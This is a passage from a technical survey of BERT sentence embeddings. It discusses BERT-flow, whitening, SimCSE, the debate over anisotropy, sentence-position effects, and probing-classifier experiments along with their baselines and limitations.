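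These results are for mean-pooled bert-base and show Spearman correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. BERT-flow starts from token vectors averaged over the last two layers. Li and colleagues fitted one version of its map on the sentences in each test dataset and another on the sentences in the inference datasets used to train Sentence-BERT. Neither version used labels.

| Dataset | Last layer | Last two layers | Map fitted on inference sentences | Map fitted on the dataset's own sentences |
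|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS Benchmark | 47.29 | 59.04 | 58.56 | 70.72 |
| SICK | 58.21 | 63.75 | 65.44 | 63.11 |
| 2012 competition | 49.07 | 57.84 | 59.54 | 63.48 |
| 2013 competition | 55.92 | 61.95 | 64.69 | 72.14 |
| 2014 competition | 54.75 | 62.48 | 64.66 | 68.42 |
| 2015 competition | 62.75 | 70.95 | 72.92 | 73.77 |
| 2016 competition | 65.19 | 69.81 | 71.84 | 75.37 |
| Average | 56.17 | 63.69 | 65.38 | 69.57 |

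Including the second-to-last layer raised BERT's STS Benchmark score by almost 12 points, and the map added almost 12 more, taking the score from 47.29 to 70.72. Across all seven datasets, the extra layer added 7.5 points on average and the map added 5.9. The extra layer alone is enough to bring BERT level with the averaged GloVe vectors that beat it in 2019.

The best scores also depended on fitting the map to sentences from the dataset being tested, including its test set. The fitting used no ratings for these sentences, but it could still adjust the map to the directions that vary most in that dataset. When Li and colleagues fitted the map on the inference sentences instead, the average gain fell to 1.7 points, and the STS Benchmark score dropped slightly. On SICK, however, fitting on the dataset's own sentences lowered the score slightly, while fitting on the inference sentences raised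 it slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that SICK resembles the inference data because its creators designed it partly to test whether one sentence implies another.

The choice of sentences may not explain the whole difference, because the two maps also had different training schedules, and the learning rate was 50 times lower for the inference sentences. A map fitted on other data can still help. For bert-large, the map fitted on inference sentences raised the STS Benchmark score from 59.56 to 68.09.

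Much simpler corrections achieve most of BERT-flow's improvement. Starting from the last-layer score of 47.29, Li and colleagues subtracted the average vector and divided each dimension by its spread, which raised the score to 55.46. Deleting the ten directions along which the vectors were largest gave 60.40. Combining the rescaling with the deletion of six directions gave 63.51, compared with 65.62 for BERT-flow. They used human-rated validation pairs to choose how many directions to delete, so the results with deletion depend slightly on human ratings.

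BERT-flow also reduced the influence of wording. On the STS Benchmark's validation set, Li and colleagues compared similarity scores with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant" are nearly identical by this measure, though their meanings are opposite. The correlation with edit distance was −25 for human ratings, −50 for BERT's cosines and −28 after BERT-flow's map. (The values are negative because similar sentences need fewer edits.) BERT's original cosines therefore tracked wording about twice as strongly as human ratings did.

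### What follows from an invertible map

If a map can be undone, anyone who has it can turn $z$ back into $u$, so the two vectors contain the same information about the sentence in Shannon's sense. The distances between different sentences' vectors can still change completely. In the three-number example, one such map divides the offset by 10 and multiplies the meaning coordinate by 10, giving $(1, 10, 3)$, $(1, 10, -3)$ and $(1, -10, 3)$. The cosine for the pair with the same meaning is still 0.84, but the cosine for the other pair falls from 0.98 to −0.82.

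The information that let BERT-flow's mapped vectors rank the sentence pairs better must therefore already have been in the original vectors, but cosine similarity between those vectors didn't capture it.

Invertibility alone would be weak evidence, because someone who had the human ratings could design a complicated invertible map to produce almost any ranking. But this map was trained without the ratings. Its only goal was to make the overall cloud of vectors rounder, and this also brought sentences with similar meanings closer together. Meaning must therefore have substantially affected the layout of the original vectors, though other things partly hid its effect.

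The simpler corrections show that STS scores can rise when the vectors lose information. Deleting ten directions permanently removes information, but it raised the score by 13 points.

It is less clear how much of BERT's shortfall the distance measure explains. When Li and colleagues trained their own version of Sentence-BERT and averaged its last two layers, it scored 78.03 on the STS Benchmark. The map closed about three-fifths of the gap between BERT's 59.04 and that score. The pooled vector may lack the rest of the meaning, or may contain it in a form that rounding out the cloud of vectors doesn't expose. Applying BERT-flow to the Sentence-BERT vectors raised their score to 81.03, so training on labelled sentence pairs hadn't removed all the distortion.

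### Whitening and SimCSE

Whitening pursues the same goal as BERT-flow with ordinary linear algebra. It finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary, called principal components, and divides each by its spread so that all of them count equally. Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, write this as

$$y_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot w_j}{\sqrt{\delta_j}}$$

where $x_i$ is a sentence's vector, $w_j$ is the $j$-th direction and $\delta_j$ measures the variation along it. Whitening is reversible if it keeps every direction that varies, but users often keep only a few. Ait-Saada and Nadif report that two earlier studies found whitening improved STS scores.

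In the three-number example, whitening removes the punctuation coordinate's advantage without giving one to meaning. Suppose a large collection contains every combination of meaning (1 or −1) and punctuation (3 or −3) equally often. Subtracting the average removes the offset, and dividing each remaining coordinate by its spread turns the three sentences into $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The pair with the same meaning and the pair with the same punctuation now both have a cosine of 0. The wrong pair no longer ranks higher, but the two pairs tie because whitening uses no information about which coordinate represents meaning.

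SimCSE, a 2021 method from Gao and colleagues, retrains BERT instead of adjusting its output. It uses contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes the others apart. The unsupervised version creates each matching pair by embedding the same sentence twice with dropout, which switches off different random parts of the network each time. The supervised version takes its pairs from the labelled inference data. Because retraining changes BERT's parameters, the argument about invertible maps doesn't apply, and a SimCSE vector may contain information that the original lacked.

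### The case against anisotropy as the cause

If crowding (anisotropy) caused the poor scores, less crowded vectors should score better. Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno (2022), in *Is Anisotropy Really the Cause of BERT Embeddings not Being Semantic?*, found no such pattern across layers, models and pooling methods. They measured crowding by the average cosine between the vectors of random Wikipedia sentences, and used the STS Benchmark to measure how well the vectors captured meaning.

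In bert-base-uncased, the version that ignores capital letters, [CLS] vectors are much less crowded than mean-pooled vectors but score much worse. The cased model is about 50% more anisotropic than the uncased one, but it scores clearly better when both are given lower-case text. Supervised SimCSE, the best of the four models, is only slightly less anisotropic than uncased BERT, the worst.

Comparing different vectors or models can't show whether crowding causes low scores, because they differ in much besides crowding. The [CLS] vector, for example, may score badly because next-sentence prediction did little to train it to reflect a single sentence's meaning. Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno ran a more informative test on one model, giving cased BERT the same sentences with and without capital letters. The score was much lower with the capitals, even though the model's pretraining text had them,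 but the average cosine barely changed.

They attribute such results to biases, by which they mean any information in a vector that is irrelevant to the sentence's meaning. Earlier work had identified word frequency, capital letters, punctuation and subwords (pieces of rarer words) as biases. To test three of these, they ran whole sentences through BERT and then left certain token vectors out of the average. Leaving out punctuation or very common words such as "the" and "of" improved the STS Benchmark score. In the upper layers, this raised the score a lot but reduced anisotropy only slightly.

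Leaving out subwords made the score slightly worse, so Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno reject subword bias as an explanation for BERT. They can't tell whether punctuation itself matters or only because commas and full stops are so common. Even after they removed all the suspect tokens, BERT still scored far below unsupervised SimCSE, and they conclude that other biases remain to be found.

Ait-Saada and Nadif reached a similar conclusion on a different task, grouping documents by topic. Across 80 combinations of model, layers, dataset and transformation, the correlations between how evenly spread the vectors were and how well the groups matched the true topics all lay between −0.15 and 0.07. One transformation, UMAP, usually made the vectors less evenly spread, yet it gave better groups than whitening. Pooling five datasets of different difficulty could hide a relationship within each of them,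 and grouping by topic is a coarser test than STS. But the result rules out the simple claim that evenly spread vectors are better.

Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno go further and predict that correcting anisotropy won't produce substantial improvements. That is hard to reconcile with the gains from BERT-flow, or even from simple rescaling. Both sets of results make sense if the corrections help for some reason other than reducing anisotropy. Rescaling removes the shared offset, which is harmless, but it also shrinks the directions along which the vectors vary most. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on fixed word vectors in which those directions were closely tied to word frequency. A method that spreads the vectors more evenly may therefore improve the ranking because it weakens the influence of word frequency and punctuation.

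### Traces of sentence position

A sentence's position in the input could also account for the unexplained part. Each token's starting vector includes a label marking it as part of the first or second sentence. Some of this label survives to the last layer because every layer adds its output to its input. Mean pooling can't average the label away because it is the same for every token in the sentence.

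Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, tested whether sentence position affects word vectors in the last layer of bert-large-uncased. They passed consecutive sentences from books through the model in pairs, then grouped each word's vectors by whether the word was in the first or second sentence. Each group's vectors were closer to their own average than to the other group's. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a group's vectors are always at least as close overall to their own average as to any other point, so some gap would appear even if position had no effect.

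Their sentence similarity test is stronger evidence. They summed the token vectors of each sentence, which gives the same cosines as averaging them. When the two sentences of an STS pair went through BERT separately, the correlation between the cosines and human ratings was 0.48. When both went through as one input, as a first and a second sentence, it fell to 0.36. On SICK it fell from 0.59 to 0.37. Both joint-input scores were below those of word2vec vectors. The sentence labels may not account for the whole drop, since in a joint input attention also mixes information from each sentence into the other's token vectors, and the second sentence starts at a later position.

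People who use BERT for sentence embeddings normally embed each sentence separately, so every sentence gets the same first-sentence label, which acts as a shared offset. The label therefore can't explain the low scores of 2019, but it does show that a feature unrelated to meaning can shift a sentence's vector enough to spoil comparisons.

### When different vectors hold the same information

Cosine similarity can also mislead about whether two vectors contain the same information. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, represented each sentence in three ways: the average of its token vectors, its [CLS] vector and the vector of one randomly chosen token. If closeness reflects shared information, the average and the [CLS] vector should be closer to each other than to the random token's vector, because both represent the whole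 sentence.

They tested four models without further training. Their BERT is the multilingual cased version, so its results may not hold for the English model. Their RoBERTa is also multilingual. DeBERTa and ELECTRA are later models based on BERT, with changes to the design or the training task. In all four, the average vector was very close to the random token's vector. The [CLS] vector was close to these two vectors only in RoBERTa, and was almost at right angles to them in DeBERTa and ELECTRA.

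Nastase and Merlo then ran the three vectors through a benchmark of 216 tasks on word forms, syntax, meaning, discourse and reasoning, using a linear probe for each task. These are the average scores for the tasks on word forms, such as whether a noun agrees with its determiner:

| Model | Average vector and [CLS] vector | Score, average | Score, [CLS] | Score, random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
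| Multilingual BERT | Dissimilar | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.559 |
| RoBERTa | Very close | 0.667 | 0.339 | 0.521 |
| DeBERTa | Almost at right angles | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.652 |
| ELECTRA | Almost at right angles | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.696 |

The cosines between vectors did not predict how similar these scores were. RoBERTa's average and [CLS] vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, but one scored twice as high as the other. ELECTRA's were almost at right angles but scored nearly the same. The random token's vector was close to the average in every model but scored much lower. The syntax tasks showed a similar pattern. ELECTRA's average and [CLS] vectors scored 0.819 and 0.774, while RoBERTa's scored 0.723 and 0.435.

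DeBERTa is a less convincing case. Nastase and Merlo describe its average and [CLS] vectors as performing similarly, but their scores differ by 13 points on word forms and 17 on syntax. The 216 tasks also provide less evidence than their number suggests. On dozens of them, including most of those about the roles that people and things play in an event, the three vectors got identical scores, so these tasks can't show whether cosine predicts differences in scores.

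Two kinds of vector could get similar scores because they encode the same information in different ways. To check this, Nastase and Merlo used 4,004 artificial English sentences with 14 patterns of phrases. Each sentence has a subject, up to two prepositional phrases and a verb phrase, and the patterns differ in the number of phrases and in whether each is singular or plural. A small network compressed a sentence's vector from 768 numbers to 5. From those 5 numbers, it had to produce a vector closer to that of a different sentence with the same pattern than to those of seven sentences with other patterns. Nastase and Merlo trained the network on one kind of vector and tested it on all three, scoring it by F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

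With multilingual BERT, a decoder trained on average vectors scored 1.00 on [CLS] vectors and on random tokens. With ELECTRA, it scored 0.999 on [CLS] vectors, even though they are nearly perpendicular to the averages it was trained on. A decoder trained on ELECTRA's [CLS] vectors scored 0.97 on the averages. DeBERTa was again the exception, with its decoder scoring only 0.33 on the kind of vector it was trained on and 0.17 on [CLS] vectors. The evidence for transfer between nearly perpendicular vectors therefore comes from ELECTRA alone.

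Large fixed offsets would explain how vectors with low cosine similarity can encode information in the same way. Suppose a sentence's average vector is $(10, 0, x)$ and its [CLS] vector is $(0, 10, x)$, where $x$ is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The cosine between them is $1/101$, or about 0.01, but a decoder that uses only the third coordinate can tell plural from singular equally well with either vector.

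The vector of a single random token was enough to identify the phrase pattern of the whole sentence, so attention must spread this information widely. Nastase and Merlo's earlier work suggests that the vectors contain separate cues, such as phrase boundaries and grammatical number, rather than the pattern as a unit, and that a decoder can assemble the pattern from these cues. The test used 14 patterns and artificial sentences, so it provides little evidence about more complicated grammar.

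Nastase and Merlo's results show that a low cosine between two vectors is no evidence that the information in them differs. Cosines between mean-pooled sentences may still be informative, because STS compares the same kind of vector for different sentences, whereas Nastase and Merlo compared different vectors for the same sentence. Offsets like those in the last example would be the same for every sentence, so they would cancel out in an STS ranking.

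## Probing classifiers: what can be read from the vector

Probing experiments reveal far more information in pretrained BERT's sentence vectors than cosine similarity does. A small classifier given only the [CLS] vector can identify whether a sentence's main verb is past or present with about 90% accuracy. It can detect almost as accurately whether two of the words have been swapped. Some of these scores are less impressive than they look, because a plain average of word vectors, which discards word order, scores just as high.

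### How a probing experiment works

To probe for tense, a researcher collects sentences whose main verbs carry a label, past or present, and runs each one through BERT to get its vector. BERT's parameters stay frozen while a small classifier learns to predict the label from the vector. The simplest kind is linear:

$$p(\text{past}\mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot s+b)}}$$

Here $s$ is the sentence's vector of 768 numbers, and training adjusts only the 768 weights in $w$ and the constant $b$. The researcher then measures the classifier's accuracy on sentences that weren't used in training.

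A probing classifier's accuracy means little without baselines. If 90% of the test sentences were in the past tense, a classifier that always answered "past" would score 90%. Researchers therefore try to make the classes equal in size, and they report the score for always guessing the largest class. Running the same test on averaged word vectors and on a copy of the network with random parameters gives two more useful baselines.

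*Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) proposed this method for any sentence embedding. Much of the earlier work examined the hidden units of one network, so it couldn't compare different kinds of embedding. The paper's three tasks tested for a sentence's length, its words and their order. Two of the tasks also gave the classifier the vectors of individual words, which makes it harder to tell what the sentence vector contributed.

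### Ten things to ask of a sentence vector

Conneau and colleagues designed ten tasks in which the classifier receives only the sentence vector. The sentences come from a large collection of books and have 5 to 28 words. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for tuning the classifier and 10,000 for testing, and its classes are meant to be equal in size.

Two tasks concern the surface of the text. In one, the classifier predicts which of six length ranges the sentence falls into. In the other, called word content, each sentence contains exactly one of 1,000 moderately common words, and the classifier predicts which one.

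Three tasks concern syntax:

- Swapped words: has someone exchanged two neighbouring words, as in "What you are doing out there?"
- Tree depth: how many levels of phrases within phrases does the sentence have, from 5 to 12? A long sentence can be shallow, and Conneau and colleagues chose the sentences so that length wouldn't give the depth away.
- Top constituents: what is the sequence of main parts? "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared" consists of an adverb phrase, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. There are 19 common sequences and a class for everything else.

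The remaining five tasks are labelled "semantic". Three involve identifying the tense of the main verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, and whether its object is singular or plural. In the odd-word task, one noun or verb is replaced at random in half the sentences. In one example, "real or a ploy" became "real or a spoonful". In the clause-order task, the two halves of some sentences are swapped. One result, "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories", is grammatical but sounds slightly odd.

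Several precautions keep probes from using shortcuts. The main verbs in the tense test don't appear as main verbs in the training sentences, so a probe can't just memorise that "walked" is past. In the odd-word task, the replacement word and its neighbours form pairs about as common as the original ones. A classifier that used only words and word pairs scored 39.9% on this task, worse than guessing.

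Conneau and colleagues kept the test sentences out of the training data for the model they trained on books, but BERT's pretraining included the same book collection. BERT may well have been trained on many of these sentences in their original form, which could help it detect the altered ones.

### Results for the [CLS] vector

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran all ten tasks on the [CLS] vector from each layer of bert-base-uncased. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first three columns of figures come from Conneau and colleagues, who used fastText for their averaged word vectors.

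| Task | Largest class | "Human" figure | Averaged word vectors | Untrained BERT, layer 12 | BERT, layer 12 | BERT, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 100 | 66.6 | 90.9 | 69.5 | 96.2 (layer 3) |
| Word content | 0.5 | 100 | 91.6 | 0.1 | 49.1 | 69.8 (layer 4) |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 84.0 | 37.1 | 27.8 | 34.7 | 41.3 (layer 6) |
| Top constituents | 5.0 | 84.0 | 68.1 | 39.3 | 76.5 | 84.1 (layer 7) |
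| Swapped words | 50.0 | 98.0 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 86.4 | 87.0 (layer 9) |
| Tense | 50.0 | 85.0 | 89.1 | 61.8 | 89.5 | 90.0 (layer 9) |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 88.0 | 82.1 | 63.8 | 84.0 | 88.1 (layer 6) |
| Object number | 50.0 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 60.3 | 78.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) |
| Odd word | 50.0 | 81.2 | 54.2 | 49.9 | 65.2 | 65.2 (layer 12) |
| Clause order | 50.0 | 85.0 | 54.8 | 49.5 | 74.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) |

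At layer 12, the [CLS] vector clearly beats averaged word vectors on four tasks: swapped words (by 36 points), clause order (20), odd word (11) and top constituents (8). Word order matters in most of these. BERT leads by less than 2 points on tense and subject number, and is slightly behind on object number and tree depth. The swapped-word and clause-order tasks are therefore the best evidence that BERT's sentence vector holds more than a list of words.

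Sentence length shows why the untrained network is worth testing. A probe can predict a sentence's length range from BERT's layer-12 [CLS] vector 90.9% of the time when the network's parameters are random, but only 69.5% of the time after pretraining. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that the trained model stores more complex information at the expense of simple information such as length. Conneau and colleagues saw a similar decline while training translation networks.

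BERT's score of 65.2% on the odd-word task is weak, and it is poor evidence that the vector reflects what makes sense. Pretraining replaced some words at random, which might have helped BERT notice odd words, but nothing in that pretraining task required the [CLS] vector to record them. Conneau and colleagues also tested a network with random parameters that took trained word vectors as input, and it scored 73.3%, well above BERT. In a preliminary comparison with people, that network labelled 83% of the sentences as altered when only about half were, and its mistakes made no obvious sense.

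### How a probe can beat the "human" figure

BERT scores 89.5% on tense, above the "human" figure of 85%, but that figure comes from a check of the test's labels, not from people taking the test. Automatic tools labelled the main verbs, and one of the researchers, who had linguistic training, checked 200 of the labels and found 85% of them correct. A reader who identified every tense correctly would therefore score 85% against these labels. The figures for tree depth, top constituents, subject number and object number were produced the same way. People recruited online judged the sentences themselves only in the tests for swapped words, odd word and clause order.

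A probe can score above 85% because it learns from labels that the same tools produced. If a parser tends to mistake the verb in a quotation for the main verb, a probe can learn to make the same mistake and be marked correct. Conneau and colleagues saw this in networks trained to reproduce the parser's output. One of these reached 95.1% on subject number, compared with the "human" figure of 88%.

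The check covered 200 sentences, so the margin of error around 85% is about 5 points either way, and the true accuracy of the labels could be close to 90%. The safe conclusion is that BERT's tense score, like that of averaged word vectors, is about as high as it can be with these labels.

### Surface, syntax, semantics?

Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT's layers form a hierarchy, with surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The two surface tasks fit this, since both peak by layer 4, but the syntactic and semantic tasks overlap. Among the syntactic tasks, tree depth peaks at layer 6, top constituents at layer 7 and swapped words at layer 9. Among the semantic tasks, subject number also peaks at layer 6, object number at layer 7, and tense and clause order at layer 9, while only the odd-word task peaks at the top.

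Some of these peaks are barely higher than the scores at other layers. From layer 5 to layer 12, tense accuracy stays between 89.5% and 90.0%. Tree depth accuracy is 40.6% at layer 2 and 41.3% at its best layer, a difference that could be due to chance in a test of 10,000 sentences. Accuracy on other tasks changes a lot across layers. Swapped-word detection starts at 50.3% in layer 1, no better than guessing, and passes 80% at layer 5.

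On average, the hierarchy holds, with a mean peak at layer 3.5 for the surface tasks, 7.3 for the syntactic ones and 8.6 for the semantic ones. If tense and the two number tasks count as syntax, the gap widens, to 7.3 for syntax and 10.5 for semantics. But this is weak evidence about where meaning is, because only two tasks then count as semantic, and on one of them, the odd-word task, BERT scores below a network with random parameters applied to trained word vectors.

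In *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020) probed the [CLS] vector of bert-base-cased for a wider set of 68 numerical features, such as the share of nouns, the depth of the parse tree and the use of subordinate clauses. They used 23,943 sentences with gold-standard grammatical annotation. Averaged over layers and features, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.69, compared with 0.38 when sentence length was the only predictor. The margin was much smaller for features of the parse tree (0.78 against 0.70), because longer sentences have bigger trees. When the researchers grouped the features by how their scores changed from layer to layer, the groups did not match the traditional levels of linguistic description.

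Depth does seem to matter for long-distance grammar. Jawahar and colleagues also replaced a verb with the mask token and trained a classifier to predict from that token's vector whether the verb should be singular or plural. When no noun of the opposite number stood between subject and verb, every layer scored above 90%. With four such nouns between them, layer 1 scored 20%, because the nearby nouns misled the classifier, and layer 9 did best with 48.9%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The test used one token's vector, not a sentence embedding.

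### Do tense and number deserve the name "semantic"?

Conneau and colleagues call the boundary between their syntactic and semantic tasks "somewhat arbitrary". They put tense and number on the semantic side because a model that treats each word as an indivisible unit has no access to endings like "-ed" and "-s", so it has to rely on what the sentence describes. This reasoning applies only partly to BERT, because its tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces, some of which are endings.

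A bigger problem is that most sentences contain several clues to the main verb's tense. In 95.2% of the tense test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe could do very well by taking a rough majority vote among the verbs, without identifying the main one. It would fail on a sentence like "She says that he left when the rain started", where the main verb is present and the other two are past, but only about 480 of the 10,000 test sentences have no majority that matches the main verb. BERT's probe got about 1,050 sentences wrong at layer 12, so it could have missed all 480 and still scored 89.5%.

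The number tasks are less redundant. The subject has the same number (singular or plural) as most of the sentence's nouns in 75.9% of cases, and the object does in 78.7%. BERT's layer-12 score on object number is also 78.7%, the same as counting nouns would achieve. It does better on subject number, with 84.0% at layer 12 and 88.1% at layer 6. This doesn't prove that the vector identifies the subject, because averaged word vectors reach 82.1% without encoding which noun is the subject.

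The "tense" that a probe detects may therefore be closer to the general pastness of the sentence. This is still information about meaning, but it is much weaker than a link between a tense and a particular event.

### The missing words

On the word content task, the probe picks the right word out of 1,000 only 49.1% of the time from BERT's final [CLS] vector, compared with 91.6% from averaged word vectors. Mean pooling helps somewhat. In *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026) reran eight of the ten tasks and report 61% for averaged BERT vectors and 50% for the [CLS] vector. They treat word content as an outlier, partly because a classifier with 1,000 possible answers has many more parameters and overfits more easily.

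A vector can hold a sentence's words even when a probe scores low on word content. Conneau and colleagues trained a network to compress a sentence into one vector and then reproduce the sentence from it, which is possible only if the vector holds the words. One version scored 17.5% on word content. They suggest that the network stores the words in a complex way that their probe can't easily read. The same may be true of BERT's vectors, and only trying to recover the sentence from them can settle that.

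Word content does not seem to explain BERT's poor results on similarity tests, because similarity training barely changes word content scores. In Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's results, averaged vectors from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, score 62.6% on word content, and a SimCSE model built on RoBERTa scores 60.8%. Conneau and colleagues did find a link across more than 40 embeddings, none from BERT. Word content was the only probing task whose scores rose with results on every practical task they tried, including STS.

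### Approximating the vector with a tree

Jawahar and colleagues also asked whether the [CLS] vector resembles something built from words and their places in the sentence. They approximated it as

$$\hat h = W\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

where $f_i$ represents word $i$, $r_i$ is a learned vector for that word's role, $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and $W$ converts the sum to BERT's 768 dimensions. What counts as a role is up to the researcher. It can be the word's position counted from the left, its place in the parse tree, or the same role for every word, which makes the sentence an unordered bag of words.

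At layer 12, the mean squared error was 0.0348 for the bag of words, 0.0305 for left-to-right positions and 0.0278 for places in the parse tree. Randomly drawn trees gave 0.0340, hardly better than no structure, so the improvement comes from the real parse. Real parse trees had the lowest error in every layer from the fifth up, but at layer 12 they reduced it by only a fifth compared with the bag of words. Jawahar and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT implicitly follows a tree-based scheme. A more cautious reading is that grammatical structure has a measurable effect on a vector that depends mostly on other things.

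### A subspace where distance follows similarity

None of these tasks asks whether a probe can read overall similarity of meaning, which is what STS measures. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, trained a probe for that. Instead of predicting a label, it learns a matrix $M$ that projects mean-pooled vectors into a smaller space, where the distance between two sentences should match the difference in meaning that people reported. Training minimises

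$$\left(\lVert M s_i - M s_j\rVert - d_{ij}\right)^2$$

where $d_{ij}$ runs from 0 for a pair with the same meaning to 1 for a pair with nothing in common. BERT itself stays frozen.

Unprojected vectors from the last layer of bert-large-cased had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings on the STS Benchmark. Projecting them to 64 dimensions raised the correlation to 0.71, and projecting them to 8 gave 0.63. The pretrained vectors therefore contain a small set of directions in which distance follows rated similarity fairly well, but ordinary distance obscures this by including hundreds of other directions. BERT-flow's gains suggested the same without using ratings, whereas this probe learned from the benchmark's own training pairs.

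Larger projections did worse, with 1,024 dimensions giving only 0.56. A matrix with 1,024 rows can copy the 64-row solution and fill the other rows with zeros, so the drop must come from the procedure failing to find the better solution, not from BERT's vectors. The score of 0.71 is therefore a lower bound on what a linear projection could do.

The 64-dimensional projection already scored 0.67 at layer 2 of 24, and later layers added only 0.04, so the layer results don't suggest that semantics is concentrated in the top layers either. Early layers probably score well because a method can get most of its score on this benchmark from vocabulary, and information about vocabulary is available from the start. In ELECTRA, a later model related to BERT, the correlation peaked at 0.74 around layers 8 to 10 and fell to about 0.5 by the final layer, so a pattern found in one model may not hold for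 related models.

Nikolaev and Padó also tested whether a projection could place a sentence closer to a statement it implies than to one it contradicts. On one of the inference datasets used to train Sentence-BERT, encoder models such as BERT reached about 93% accuracy in their lower layers. On a dataset that people wrote to fool language models, these models mostly scored near the 50% expected from guessing and occasionally reached about 60%. Much of the success on the easier dataset probably comes from cues in the wording.

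### What further training makes harder to read

Less can often be read from the vectors after similarity training, which suggests that the training does not simply improve them. On seven of Conneau and colleagues' tasks, leaving out word content, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher report an average of 75.9% for plain averaged RoBERTa vectors and 64.5% for the SimCSE model built on RoBERTa, the same as for averaged GloVe vectors. The score for tense is almost unchanged, but top constituents drops from 75.0% to 56.7% and clause order from 73.2% to 60.0%. Training on other tasks can have a similar effect. Miaschi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognise an English writer's native language and found their 68 features harder to read from the vectors afterwards, especially in the upper layers.

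This makes sense because similarity training rewards giving paraphrases similar vectors. Two paraphrases may have quite different phrase structures, so encoding that structure would make their vectors less similar.

The loss affects tasks that use the embeddings. Sancheti, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Less Mature is More Adaptable for Sentence-level Language Modeling*, fed frozen sentence embeddings, one per sentence, into a new network that processes sequences of sentences. The tasks were to put shuffled sentences back in order, label the role of each sentence in a scientific abstract, and judge whether a passage implies a statement. Mean-pooled pretrained BERT did better overall than Sentence-BERT and SimCSE, although Sentence-BERT came closer on general text than on scientific text. For ordering the sentences of scientific abstracts, even averaged vectors from BERT's first layer beat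 Sentence-BERT.

Sancheti and colleagues argue that "less mature" vectors adapt more easily to new tasks. They use "maturity" for both the amount of fine-tuning and the depth of the layer, and acknowledge that they didn't separate the two. Scores on the MTEB benchmark didn't predict success. For ordering scientific sentences, the correlation across encoders was −0.53 with MTEB scores and 0.59 with scores on Conneau and colleagues' probing tasks, though neither figure is precise with only seven encoders. Of the two [CLS] vectors that the software returns, the plain last-layer vector worked better than the pooler output.

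The new network has about 86 million parameters, far more than a simple probe, so it can use information that a linear classifier would miss. Comparing it with a fine-tuned BERT that received every token gives a rough idea of what a single vector per sentence leaves out. The network was right 68.3% of the time when putting five-sentence stories in order, compared with 61.2% for BERT. BERT did better at judging implications, where single words can decide the answer, with 47.4% compared with 43.8% for the network.

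### Sentence patterns with a meaning of their own

Some linguists hold that sentence patterns have meanings apart from the words in them. Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, tested whether BERT's vectors distinguish four such patterns: transfer ("She gave him a book"), progress along a path ("He fought his way to the top"), causing a change of state ("She painted the wall red") and causing motion ("He pushed the cart into the garage"). They took 200 examples of each from fiction and ran them through bert-base-uncased without further training.

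From layer 2 onwards, a linear probe on the [CLS] vector identified the pattern more than 90% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The four groups of [CLS] vectors were most distinct at layer 4 and slightly less so afterwards. If these patterns are units of meaning, as Liu and Wu believe, BERT separates this kind of meaning best in its lower half.

The words themselves could account for much of this. Every example of the "way" pattern contains the word "way", and Liu and Wu found the transfer examples by searching for a verb followed closely by a pronoun or name and then a noun. Verbs like "give" are also far more common in one pattern than in the others. Averaged word vectors might do nearly as well as BERT, but Liu and Wu report no such baseline. It is also puzzling that probes on the verb and object vectors scored no better than chance at layer 1, since the object in a quarter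 of the sentences is the word "way", which should be easy to recognise so early in the network. A fairer test would use the same verbs and nouns in all four patterns, so that only their arrangement differed.

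## What a probe's accuracy does and does not prove

Liu and Wu's probe may have recognised sentence patterns by their words, and probes can also succeed in other unintended ways. A high score shows only that a classifier can predict the label from the vector. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the method's shortcomings and proposed improvements. Four doubts matter most for BERT. The probe may have learned the task by itself, the result may be trivial because a vector can't hold more information than its sentence, the probe may be detecting a property that is only correlated with the label, or the model may not use the information that the probe finds. Most experiments on these doubts use the vectors of single tokens, so they provide only indirect evidence about sentence embeddings.

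### What a probe can learn by itself

Researchers train probes on thousands of labelled examples, so a flexible probe might memorise the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk by giving probes arbitrary labels. Their real task was to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. If "dog" happened to draw the tag for adverbs, the correct answer for "dog" was always "adverb". Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to identify the word from its vector and memorise the tag. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

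$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, another model from 2018 that gives words contextual vectors. These are results in per cent for its first contextual layer:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
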